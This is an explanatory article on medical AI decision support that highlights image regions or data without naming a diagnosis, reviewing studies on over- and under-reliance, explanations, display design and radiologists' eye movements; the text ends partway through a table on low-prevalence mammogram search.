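# AI decision support that highlights information without recommending a decision

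## What counts as highlighting without a verdict?

AI decision support is software that helps a person make a decision, such as how to read a scan or which treatment to choose. Most such systems suggest an answer, and many give reasons for it. A smaller group only marks part of an image, brings up a fact from a patient's record or sets out evidence on several possibilities, and leaves the person to draw the conclusion. Interest in these designs comes largely from the fact that people often accept wrong AI answers and dismiss some of the right ones.

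The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes a chest X-ray from a 71-year-old man's health check-up. A thoracic radiologist with 16 years of experience first read it as normal, and an AI system then found a possible lung cancer in it. Software could present that finding in at least four ways. It could only draw a box around the shadow. It could draw the same box and print a suspicion score next to it, such as 89%. It could print "probable lung cancer" and lay a heat map over the lung, with colours that run from blue to red as the estimated probability of a nodule rises. This third display is roughly the one in RSNA's example. Or the software could print an instruction to order a CT scan.

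With only the box, the radiologist still has to work out whether the shadow is a tumour, an old scar or a blood vessel, and decide what to do about it. The score does part of that work by estimating how likely the shadow is to matter. The named diagnosis identifies the shadow for the radiologist, with the heat map as a reason. The instruction gives the next step, and a doctor could follow it without forming any view of the shadow.

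A highlighting design is decision support that selects or marks information relevant to a decision but names no answer or action. A recommend-and-explain design names an answer or action and gives reasons for it, such as a heat map or a sentence of text. The bare instruction to order a CT scan lacks reasons, but for most purposes it belongs with the designs that recommend. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same distinction between "information-driven" and "recommendation-driven" support. Most research has studied designs that recommend. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) describes a field focused largely on model predictions that users accept or reject, and the systematic review *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (Gomez, Cho and colleagues, 2023) found that simple exchanges of this sort dominate.

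Highlighting and giving a verdict differ only in degree, because even a plain box tells the reader something about the system's verdict. *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System* (Hong, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial chest X-ray system that gives each suspected abnormality a confidence score from 0 to 100%. At the manufacturer's default setting, the system displays only findings that score at least 15%. A reader who knew this could infer from a plain outline that the score was at least 15%, and from an unmarked film that no finding had scored that high. Regulators still have to draw a line somewhere, and guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats a mark that directs attention as detection and an added probability of malignancy as diagnosis.

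A display further along the continuum does not necessarily give more help. Tang, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Artificial Intelligence User Interfaces*, showed ten radiologists the output of one chest X-ray system as text alone, as text with a confidence score, and as text with a score and an image overlay. The radiologists had 25 seconds per film. Their area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a summary of accuracy on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.82 with no AI to 0.87 with text alone. Neither of the fuller displays differed detectably from no AI, yet eight of the ten radiologists preferred the fullest one. The study was small and the time limit may have hurt performance with the fuller displays, so it settles little about which display is best. It does show that the same finding can have different effects depending on how it is displayed.

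### The main forms

Region marks are boxes, outlines or dots that software places on an image to direct the eye. They are the oldest and simplest form of highlighting. The person still decides whether the marked area is abnormal, what it is, and whether anything outside the marks matters. A heat map can also serve as a region mark. In the system that Hong and colleagues tested, the coloured overlay showed where the abnormality lay, and its colour indicated the confidence score that the outline version printed as a number. If the same overlay appeared beside a named diagnosis, it would be an explanation.

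A flag tells the user that a case has some property, such as a high risk of deterioration, without saying what to do. The user has to judge whether the flag is right and how to respond. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) notes that highly trained users often complain about alerts for cases that are irrelevant or that they already know about, and that these alerts add to their work.

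Some software highlights passages in a document or values in a record. Mastrianni and colleagues built a display for emergency teams treating injured children. It collects vital signs and examination findings as the team reports them, picks out the abnormal ones, and uses colour to show which vital signs are changing. Sivaraman and colleagues built displays for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their software finds the 100 most similar patient states in a large hospital database and lists the features on which the current patient differs most from them. In both cases the doctor has to put the facts together.

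A more ambitious form of highlighting shows the evidence for and against each option. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes what he calls evaluative AI and sketches a screen for diagnosing skin lesions. The screen puts three of seven possible diagnoses in bold as plausible. The doctor picks one to examine, say basal cell carcinoma, and sees what supports it (the lesion is on the back, it has scarring, it sometimes bleeds) next to what counts against it (its asymmetric shape, itchiness and a recent change of colour). The doctor weighs the evidence, but the software has already made part of the decision by setting four diagnoses aside.

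A system can show a person similar past cases and let them judge which resemblances matter. In *Never tell me the odds*, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) gave doctors explanations by example, one for each possible outcome, instead of advice. Sixteen orthopaedists first read X-rays alone, then gave a final diagnosis after seeing the examples. Their confidence improved, but their accuracy did not notably improve. Cabitza and colleagues count the added confidence as a benefit, which seems right only if it was confidence in correct diagnoses.

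### Cases near the line

A risk score doesn't specify an action, so taken literally it is highlighting, but doctors don't always take it that way. When Mastrianni and colleagues showed draft displays to emergency physicians, one objected to the label "medium risk" and asked, "is it recommended, or is it not?" The physician wanted a recommendation and couldn't tell whether the label was one.

Whether a score amounts to a verdict depends on what it estimates. If a doctor has to decide whether a child needs a blood transfusion, a 95% probability that the child needs one is an answer with a confidence level. A 30% chance of dying during the hospital stay does not settle whether to give fluids or drugs. Sivaraman and colleagues built displays of both kinds. One shows a sepsis patient's overall risk of death. Another lets the doctor select a treatment plan, shows the risk among similar patients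 who received it, and marks any statistically significant difference from the other plans. A doctor who tries each plan can work out which one the data support, and the researchers accept that this amounts to inferring a recommendation. They say the same of a display that only reports how often earlier clinicians chose each treatment in similar cases. Miller similarly worries that if a system shows probabilities for every option, people may fix on the most probable one as they would on a recommendation.

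A flag is harder to classify when it corresponds one-to-one to an action. For example, a helpline worker might have to choose between sending medical help and calling the police, under a policy of calling the police whenever there is a risk of violence. The flag "risk of violence" and the advice "call the police" then carry the same information. The flag leaves out the step from fact to action, but the worker already knows that step. The flag still counts as highlighting under the definition above, because it names a property of the case and leaves the worker free to notice that the policy fits this caller badly. Whether such a small difference changes behaviour is an empirical question.

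Some software computes a diagnosis and generates a heat map to explain it, but shows only the heat map. Miller discusses designs of this kind as cognitive forcing, which means techniques that make people think before they see the AI's answer, for instance by withholding it for a while. He argues that these designs are still recommendation-driven because the explanation covers only the machine's own decision and not the alternatives. He is right about what the explanation covers, but a person who never sees the label has no named answer to accept. Such a display therefore counts here as highlighting, with the reservation that one hidden answer determined what was highlighted. How well the answer is hidden also varies. A red patch gives the label away when the only question is whether a chest film shows a nodule, but when a skin lesion has seven candidate diagnoses, a red patch over the lesion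 reveals very little about which one the software chose.

In all these cases, the definition is based on what a display names, but how much of a verdict a person can infer from the display depends on the decision they are making. A box on an X-ray is close to a verdict on whether the film is abnormal, but far from one on what treatment the patient needs.

### Four stages of automation

An engineering framework helps distinguish the forms. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a way to decide how far to automate each of four stages of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and acting. For the chest X-ray, the stages and the designs match roughly as follows.

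| Stage | What the software does with the X-ray | Designs at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Directs attention to the shadow | Region marks, highlighted passages and data, retrieved similar cases |
| Analysing it | Estimates how suspicious the shadow is | Risk scores, flags, evidence for and against each option |
| Selecting a decision | Names a diagnosis or advises a CT scan | Recommend-and-explain designs |
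| Acting | Books the CT scan | Automation with no human decision |

Highlighting designs stop before selecting a decision. The table sorts them by what the software shows the person, which can be much less than it has computed. For example, a program that draws a plain box has usually analysed and scored the whole image first. Some displays fit two rows. Miller's screen presents evidence, which is analysis, but it also gives a shortlist of three diagnoses, which begins the selection. A display of similar cases also moves down the table, closer to selection, if the software counts what other doctors did. One of the cues that Sivaraman and colleagues designed appears when more than 60% of similar cases received the same plan, which leaves the doctor little to select.

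### Measuring reliance and accuracy

Over-reliance means ending with the AI's answer when that answer is wrong. Under-reliance means ending with a wrong answer although the AI's answer was right. Suppose a radiologist reads 100 X-rays as normal or abnormal with an AI that is right about 80 of them, and the results come out like this:

| | AI right (80 films) | AI wrong (20 films) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist ends right | 72 | 8 |
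| Radiologist ends wrong | 8 (under-reliance) | 12 (over-reliance) |

The rate of over-reliance is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and the rate of under-reliance is 8 out of 80, or 10%. A researcher who divided by all 100 films would report over-reliance of 12%. Counting only the films on which the radiologist gave up a correct first reading would give another figure, so when two experiments seem to disagree, it matters which formula each one used. The radiologist here is right on 80 films, the same number as the AI alone. A new display that cut over-reliance from 12 films to 6 but raised under-reliance from 8 to 14 would leave the radiologist's total at 80.

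Highlighting designs don't give an answer, so researchers who define reliance as ending up with the AI's answer have to supply one by convention. On an X-ray, they can treat any mark as "abnormal" and an unmarked film as "normal". There is no obvious convention for a list of unusual laboratory values, so reliance in this sense may have no clear meaning there.

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases correctly identified, and specificity is the share of healthy cases correctly cleared. Hong and colleagues used 249 X-rays, of which 162 showed a clinically significant abnormality and 87 did not. The AI alone correctly identified an abnormality on about 137 of the 162, a sensitivity of 84.6%, and correctly left about 61 of the 87 unmarked, a specificity of 70.1%. Five trainee radiologists who read the same films with the AI's marks had an average sensitivity of between 68% and 72%, depending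 on the style of mark, and a specificity of about 89%. They rejected many of the AI's false alarms but also a good number of its correct finds, which is under-reliance on a highlighting design. The trainees never read the films without AI, so these figures cannot show whether the marks helped them overall. A reader can always raise sensitivity by calling more films abnormal, but specificity then falls. Two other measures, discriminability and criterion, separate that kind of shift from a real gain in telling diseased cases from healthy ones.

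Some experiments ask people for a probability instead of a yes or no. These answers can be graded with the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A doctor who estimates an 80% chance of cancer for a patient who has it scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the same doctor estimates 30% for a healthy patient, that case scores (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, and the average is 0.065. Lower scores are better. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1. Because the score depends only on the person's probabilities and the outcomes, it works equally well whether or not the AI has named an answer.

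## Why leave out the recommendation?

The argument for leaving out the recommendation rests on four claims about what people do once they have seen one: they anchor on it, they are more easily persuaded by a wrong one if it comes with an explanation, they make less use of what only they know, and they think less about the case. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others. There is also good evidence of the opposite failure, in which doctors ignore an AI that is right.

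### Anchoring on a stated answer

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, even when the evidence points elsewhere. Automation bias is the related tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes a chest X-ray experiment that gives an idea of how far a stated answer can sway a doctor. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and elsewhere had 220 physicians read eight films each. Of the physicians, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. A simulated AI gave a diagnosis for each film, which the physician could accept, modify or reject. The advice was right on six films and wrong on two chosen at random.

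Some physicians saw the diagnosis with a box around the area that supposedly led to it, which the researchers call a local explanation. Others saw it with a similar image from an earlier case, a global explanation. The physicians' accuracy was as follows.

| Explanation shown with the diagnosis | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Local (box on the film) | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Global (similar earlier image) | 85.3% | 26.1% |

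Any film could come with either kind of advice, so the difficulty of the films can't explain gaps of 59 to 69 percentage points. The advice must have changed a large share of the diagnoses. But nobody in the experiment read the films without AI, so the gaps combine the help from right advice with the harm from wrong advice, and the experiment can't separate the two.

If anchoring is the cause, an AI's answer should have more influence when people see it before they form their own view. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) tested this with photographs of skin. In the first experiment, 623 people with no medical background judged whether each of 12 images showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or an ordinary mole. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right on exactly ten of them.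 In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the much harder task of typing in their three most likely diagnoses for each of 12 images, drawn from a pool of more than 30 skin conditions. The AI was right on about 79% of these images.

Some participants answered before seeing the AI's prediction and could then revise their answer. Others saw the image and the prediction together, answered, and then answered again with the prediction hidden. The researchers called participants "deferential" if they were wrong on every image the AI got wrong. Seeing the AI's prediction first raised the share of deferential laypeople by 8.4 percentage points on average, but the increase was not statistically significant after controlling for other differences between people. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in those who also read a written explanation. The order made no detectable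 difference to accuracy in the final round of either experiment.

The data on this order effect are less clear than *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* suggests. That article, from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, presents the effect as the weak point in physicians' resistance to bad advice. But the measure of deference depends on only two or three images per person, and it can't distinguish someone who followed the AI into a mistake from someone who would have made a mistake anyway. Without AI, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so many of them would have missed those images on their own. Overall, there is strong evidence that a stated answer sways people, but only suggestive evidence that showing it first makes matters worse.

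### Explanations and wrong answers

An explanation is supposed to help people accept more of an AI's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones. The dermatology experiments tested this by varying what came with the prediction. One group saw only the prediction and the AI's confidence in it. A second also saw a heat map of the image regions that contributed most to the prediction, and a third saw similar images with the same diagnosis. A fourth read reasons written in plain English by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

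Among the laypeople, AI help of any kind raised accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8% on average. The table shows the percentage-point change for each display.

| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

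The text made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. Compared with the bare prediction, it added 4.8 points when the AI was right and took away another 6.5 when it was wrong, and the extra loss was statistically significant. Xu and colleagues describe an unusual but harmless mole that the AI mistook for a melanoma. The text pointed to real irregularities in the mole and matched them to the textbook signs of cancer, with remarks such as "The shape of one half does not match the other half". A dermatologist might know that harmless moles can look like that, but a layperson has little basis for questioning the argument. The text persuaded people even when dermatologists had rated its quality as low.

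But the people who read the text had the largest overall gain. The AI was right five times out of six, so following it more closely helped. If people reacted to a less accurate AI as they did in the table, the text would do worse than the bare prediction only if the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%. That figure is a rough extrapolation, since people might well trust a poorer system less.

The first row of the table matters most for the choice between highlighting and recommending. Laypeople lost 14.6 points when they saw a wrong prediction with no explanation, about 70% of the loss with the text. Removing the explanation but keeping the answer would therefore leave most of the harm in place, which suggests that the answer is the larger problem. However, no group saw a heat map or similar images without a prediction, so the experiment can't show what highlighting alone would have done.

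The physicians responded differently. AI help raised the accuracy of their first-choice diagnosis by 21.5 points. The bare prediction helped them most, by 25.8 points, and the text helped least, by 17.7. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians performed best with only a prediction, but the difference between the two displays could easily be due to chance. Wrong predictions barely lowered the physicians' accuracy with any display. The researchers attribute this to expertise, and they found that 320 medical students who did the same task deferred to the AI more often. Expertise probably does help, but the physicians had been right so rarely without AI that they had few correct answers to lose, which may explain some of their apparent resistance to wrong predictions.

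One clear benefit of the text was that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with the text, against 0.08 without AI. A doctor who knows when to be unsure can order a test or ask a colleague, and the accuracy figures don't capture that benefit.

The chest X-ray experiment found similar effects of explanations. When the AI was right, physicians who saw a box were 7.5 percentage points more accurate than those who saw a similar image. When it was wrong, they were 2.5 points less accurate, but each physician saw only two cases with wrong advice, so that difference could easily be chance. The box helped radiologists when the AI's reported confidence was low, and other physicians when it was high. Three quarters of the advice was correct, so the figures in the table imply an overall accuracy of about 75.5% with the box and 70.5% with the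 similar image, compared with 75% for following the advice every time.

Explanations can also help specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had an average balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 79.9% with the AI's prediction alone and 82.7% when they also had an explanation. The gain was statistically significant, but only 34 dermatologists improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. So the claim that explanations make wrong answers more persuasive has good support for laypeople but weaker support for doctors. Even if the claim is true, explanations don't necessarily make decisions worse overall.

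### Knowledge that only the person has

A doctor who has examined a patient knows things that the AI doesn't, such as how the patient looks or what the family said. Ideally, the doctor would treat the AI's recommendation as a summary of the AI's information and adjust it to account for these things. But the doctor may instead accept it as a judgement on the whole case.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, examined one version of this worry in an online experiment. Their 752 participants played hiring managers and judged whether each candidate should be hired. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. The researchers determined the correct answers with a formula that weighted these ratings by 1, 1.2 and 1.5, so personality fit mattered most. Participants had to work out the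 pattern from ten past hiring decisions and earned 7.5 cents for each correct answer.

In the first 20 rounds, participants saw only education and experience, the same two ratings the AI had. In the next 20, they also saw personality fit. The AI never had this rating, and the researchers told participants so. In every round, participants made a decision alone, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. One group saw only the recommendation. A second also read a short passage of the AI's reasoning, and a third read a longer version with three lines of reasoning that reached the same conclusion.

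| Reasoning shown | Agreement with AI, same information | Agreement with AI, extra rating | Accuracy gain from extra rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Participants sensibly agreed with the AI less often once they had information it lacked. Those who had read its reasoning adjusted less and gained less from the extra rating. The length of the reasoning made little difference. Everyone had already made an independent decision in each round, so the effect can't come simply from seeing the AI's answer first.

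The crowding out was only partial. Even with the extensive reasoning, participants kept more than four fifths of the gain that the group without reasoning got from the extra rating. Some of the shortfall may also have a harmless cause. Reading the reasoning made people slightly more accurate in the first 20 rounds, when following the AI was a good policy, so they had less room to improve. The experiment is good evidence that an AI's reasoning makes people use their own knowledge less, but it doesn't show whether the recommendation itself does so, because all three groups saw one. Testing that would require a fourth group that received some of the AI's analysis without its recommendation.

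### Less thought about the case

The claim that people think less when given an answer is plausible but hard to test. Researchers can't observe thought directly, so most measure time instead. In the chest X-ray experiment, physicians who saw a box considered the advice for less time than those who saw a similar X-ray. They also agreed with the AI's diagnosis sooner, even when it was wrong. The researchers call this "reliance without verification". That interpretation is reasonable, but a box is also quicker to check than a second X-ray, so physicians may have saved some of that time without checking less carefully.

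Other studies found no saving. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), 125 participants read scans with and without AI advice, and the advice did not reduce reading time. The confidence results from the dermatology study even indicate the opposite. Physicians' confidence became a better guide to their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues suggest this was because caution about language models made them engage more closely with the text. This fourth claim has the least support in these studies.

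### Status displays and command displays

The AI experiments above are limited as evidence for highlighting because every participant who gets AI help sees an answer. The experiments vary the answer's explanation, timing or correctness. Aviation offers a direct comparison between information and instructions, since engineers there distinguished status displays from command displays long before the current generation of AI. A status display, which shows the pilot what condition the aircraft is in, is a highlighting design in the terms used here. A command display shows the pilot what to do about that condition, which makes it a recommendation without reasons.

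Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared status displays with command displays in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*. In their study, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no decision aid, nine had a status display and nine had a command display. When the information was accurate, both displays helped pilots handle the ice. When it was inaccurate, pilots with either display did worse than pilots with no aid. The drop in performance was especially large with the command display, and also when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

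This experiment comes close to testing the argument for highlighting. A pilot who reads that ice is forming still has to choose a response, and while choosing may notice that the aircraft isn't behaving as the display implies, whereas a pilot who follows a command can skip that step. But the experiment had only nine pilots per group, and wrong information on the status display misled pilots even without an instruction attached.

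A meta-analysis of 18 experiments tested for the same trade-off in aviation, process control and other fields. It ranked the systems within each experiment by how much they automated, using the four stages from acquiring information to acting. More automation was associated with better performance while the system worked, with an average rank correlation of 0.51 (0 means no relationship and 1 means the rankings match perfectly). It was also associated with worse performance after the system failed (−0.34) and poorer awareness of the situation (−0.29). The harm appeared most likely when a system went beyond analysing information and selected an action, a step that highlighting designs leave to the person.

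That boundary is encouraging for highlighting, but "failure" in the meta-analysis mostly meant that the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand. A pilot whose autopilot has switched off knows it has, and may struggle mainly because of lost practice and awareness. A doctor shown a confident but wrong diagnosis gets no such signal and may trust it.

Jamieson and Skraaning consider the selection of the 18 experiments reasonable, but they have reservations about using such data to predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can predict. A hospital is arguably such a system, since a radiologist's report passes through several other people before anyone treats the patient. The display research gives a good reason to test highlighting in medicine, but it can't replace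 those tests.

### When doctors ignore good advice

The danger discussed so far is that people follow the AI too readily, but many medical studies find that they don't follow it enough. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, asked eight practising radiologists to look for clinically significant prostate cancer on MRI scans, a task on which even experienced readers often disagree. The AI indicated whether it had found cancer and outlined any suspicious area. The study used biopsy results as the correct answers.

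In the first study, the radiologists read 75 cases. For each case, they made their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final diagnosis. At least 30 days later, they read 100 cases in a second study, half of them repeats. This time they first received a summary of how they and the AI had performed, and they saw the AI's output from the start of each case.

| | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI | AI alone |
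|---|---|---|---|
| First study (75 cases) | 63.2% | 66.2% | 69.3% |
| Second study (100 cases) | not measured | 69.6% | 76.0% |

The AI made the radiologists more accurate, but they would have been even more accurate if they had simply copied its answers. The gap between the radiologists with AI and the AI alone was statistically significant in the second study. In the first study, the gap was significant on the 50 cases that both studies shared, but not across all 75 cases.

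In the first study, radiologists initially disagreed with the AI on an average of about 23 of the 75 cases and changed their minds on 20.4% of those, or fewer than five. They kept their own answer on the other 18 or so and were right on 44.4% of them, or about eight. The AI was right on the other ten or so, since the only possible answers were cancer and no cancer. Radiologists in the second study knew their own track record, but they were right less often when they overruled the AI. They overruled it on about 22 of the 100 cases and were right on 35.3% of these, so they corrected nearly eight of its mistakes and rejected about 14 of its correct answers.

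Over-reliance alone cannot produce a result like this, because a radiologist who accepted every answer would be exactly as accurate as the AI. To be less accurate, a person has to reject more of its right answers than its wrong ones. The radiologists fell short of the AI because they overruled it too often when it was right. They also over-relied on it. By the same arithmetic, they accepted about 16 of its 24 mistakes in the second study, and catching more of those would have raised their accuracy above the AI's.

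People evidently anchor on their own first answer too. Asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's output is a common remedy for automation bias, and Zewe mentions it as a possible lesson of the dermatology study. In the prostate study, radiologists who diagnosed first were very reluctant to change their answers. When they saw the AI's output first, their final answers matched it on 78.4% of cases, compared with 75.5% earlier, when they had diagnosed first. The difference is small, and the feedback and the new cases may account for some of it.

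Gaube and colleagues compared under-reliance on correct AI advice with over-reliance on incorrect advice. Radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees from ten countries read head CT scans for bleeding inside the skull. Each person reviewed 50 cases three times in separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus explanatory annotations on the scan. Under-reliance harmed diagnostic performance more than over-reliance did, and it was associated with high uncertainty. The annotations reduced under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult cases with bleeding, perhaps because people could look at the marked spot and see blood they had missed.

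The pattern extends beyond one kind of scan. *Calibrating Reliance* reports simulations with more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee MRI, heart traces and endoscopy. AI advice raised average accuracy by only two percentage points, and failing to use good advice was both more common and more harmful than over-reliance. All the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, which may have made them more reluctant to use its advice.

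In a working paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz compared radiologists with an ideal reader who combines all the evidence by the rules of probability. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and failed to allow for the overlap between the two. A radiologist and an AI that look at the same film are likely to misread the same shadow, so when they agree, the AI's opinion adds less than an independent one would. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case to either a human or the AI, and rarely to a human with AI help.

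### The cost of withholding a right answer

Under-reliance weakens the argument for withholding recommendations, because withholding them also removes the ones that are right. If doctors already make too little use of correct advice, giving them less of it could make things worse. Highlighting doesn't force anyone to pay attention either. The trainee radiologists whom Hong and colleagues tested dismissed many correct marks.

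By a rough estimate from the dermatology experiment, laypeople who see only the AI's prediction and confidence get nearly five more images right per 100 than they would without AI, if the AI is right on 83. They gain about 7.2 where the AI is right and lose about 2.4 where it is wrong. A highlighting design that eliminated the whole loss would still have to keep two thirds of the 7.2 to do as well. It might do so if marking the right part of the image were enough for people to reach the right answer themselves. This seems doubtful for laypeople looking at moles, because the difficulty lies in knowing what an irregular border means. A radiologist who has overlooked a small bleed, however, may need only to have the spot pointed out. The annotations in the study by Gaube and colleagues helped in such cases, although they came with an answer.

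The balance also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If users reacted the same way, the gains and losses from showing the bare prediction would cancel out at an AI accuracy of about 63%. Below that, showing it would do more harm than good on average. An AI can easily be that inaccurate for some groups of patients even when its overall accuracy is high, and the doctor often can't tell which group a patient belongs to.

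Counting correct answers treats all mistakes as equally serious, but they aren't. Most of the laypeople's improvement came from recognising harmless moles as harmless. That spares people worry and needless appointments, but if someone dismisses a melanoma because the AI called it harmless, that one mistake could outweigh many such gains. For a different disease, or for doctors who know something important that the AI doesn't, leaving out the AI's answer could lead to more correct answers.

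## How does a mark on a medical image change what a clinician finds?

A region mark helps only if it addresses the reason a reader would have missed something. Suppose a chest X-ray shows a small nodule partly hidden by a rib. The radiologist may never look at it, which is a search error. They may look too briefly to recognise anything unusual, which is a recognition error. Or they may study the spot but mistake it for a blood vessel, which is a decision error. Researchers distinguish these errors by tracking where the radiologist looks and for how long.

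Search errors happen partly because people don't cover an image evenly. Llewellyn-Thomas and Lansdown found this in 1963, in what *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* calls the first reported eye-position study in medical imaging. CT scans, which are stacks of slices, are even harder to cover fully. The review *How visual search relates to visual diagnostic performance* describes two habits among people looking for lung nodules in these scans. "Scanners" search a whole slice before moving to the next, while "drillers" keep their eyes on one quarter of the lung and scroll quickly through the stack. Drillers covered more of the lung and found more nodules, but they also tended to have more experience.

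Even so, search errors are probably the minority. According to *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, readers never looked directly at about a third of the lung nodules they missed; they looked at the rest but didn't report them. Decision errors seem to matter even more in breast screening. AuntMinnie's *Interactive use of mammo CAD may improve mass detection* reports that Nico Karssemeijer, who developed detection software for mammograms (breast X-rays), told a radiology meeting in 2008 that misinterpretation causes far more missed cancers than oversight does.

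A box can correct a search error almost completely, provided the radiologist recognises the nodule when looking at it. It can also help with a recognition error by prompting the radiologist to look again for longer. A decision error is harder to correct because the radiologist has already seen the nodule and rejected it, and the box adds only that the software marked the spot as suspicious. That is a good reason to reconsider if the software is usually right. But Karssemeijer said that many radiologists had little confidence in the systems of the time, which marked too many harmless spots.

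### Where the eyes go

In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) studied how boxes marking suspicious regions affect radiologists' gaze. CAD, or computer-aided detection, is the older name for software that marks such regions. Three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which showed a single nodule or mass. The researchers placed the boxes themselves to imitate an AI with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and told the radiologists these figures. The boxes carried no scores. At least two weeks later, the radiologists read the same X-rays without boxes.

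On the 96 films with a correct box, the radiologists' eyes reached the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner and stayed on it 1.3 seconds longer. A box meant to prevent search and recognition errors should have these effects. More surprisingly, the radiologists also spent 4.9 seconds longer on each film and covered about 10 percentage points more of the lungs. Matsumoto and colleagues interpret this as finding the nodule fast and then verifying it thoroughly.

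The wider search may have come from the order of the sessions rather than from the boxes. All three radiologists read the films with boxes first, so they may have been slower and more careful because the task was unfamiliar. One of them called 13 of the 48 healthy, unmarked films abnormal in the first session but only three of the same films in the second. Those films had no boxes in either session, so either something else about the first session was different or the boxes on other films had made this radiologist more suspicious in general.

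In another eye-tracking study, by Gommers and colleagues (summarised by Matsumoto and colleagues), mammogram readers with AI support looked longer at the lesions but covered less of the breast, and their accuracy improved. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) reports that, in eye-tracking work on CT scans of the colon, marks drew radiologists' attention to polyps sooner and also lengthened the reading. There is therefore good evidence that a correct mark draws the eye, but whether it also reduces search elsewhere seems to depend on the kind of image, and perhaps on the reader.

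The three chest radiologists responded differently to the boxes. Twelve of the films showed a nodule but had no box in either session. One radiologist found eight of these nodules in the session without boxes, but only two in the session where other films had boxes. The same radiologist correctly cleared seven of 12 healthy films without boxes, but only two when each had a false box. The other two radiologists found slightly more of the unmarked nodules in the session with boxes, and false boxes misled one of them on only one film and the other on two. An average over the three would have hidden that one reader nearly always followed the boxes.

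### Wrong marks and missing marks

Screening makes this harder because disease is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Experts missed a much higher percentage of the cancers there than six radiologists did when they later read all 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer. People who rarely find what they are looking for tend to stop searching sooner and want more evidence before reporting it.

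Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, tested whether boxes marking possible cancers help people find them when cancer is rare. Radiologists can't spare the time for thousands of trials, so the researchers trained people with no medical background to recognise one kind of cancerous mass, which they had pasted into real mammograms. In the main condition, 24 participants each judged 5,000 images, of which 100 contained the cancer. A red box surrounded the cancer in 60 of these images, was in the wrong place in 20, and was absent from 20. About a quarter of the healthy images also had a box. For comparison, participants also judged 200 images, half of which contained the cancer.

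The table shows the percentage of cancers that participants missed. Its first row comes from a separate experiment with 24 other people, who never saw any boxes.

| | Cancer in 50% of images | Cancer in 2% of images |
|---|---|---|
| No boxes in the experiment | 0.7% | 10.2% |
| Box on the cancer | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Box in the wrong place | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| Boxes in use, but none on this image | 1.7% | 25.8% |

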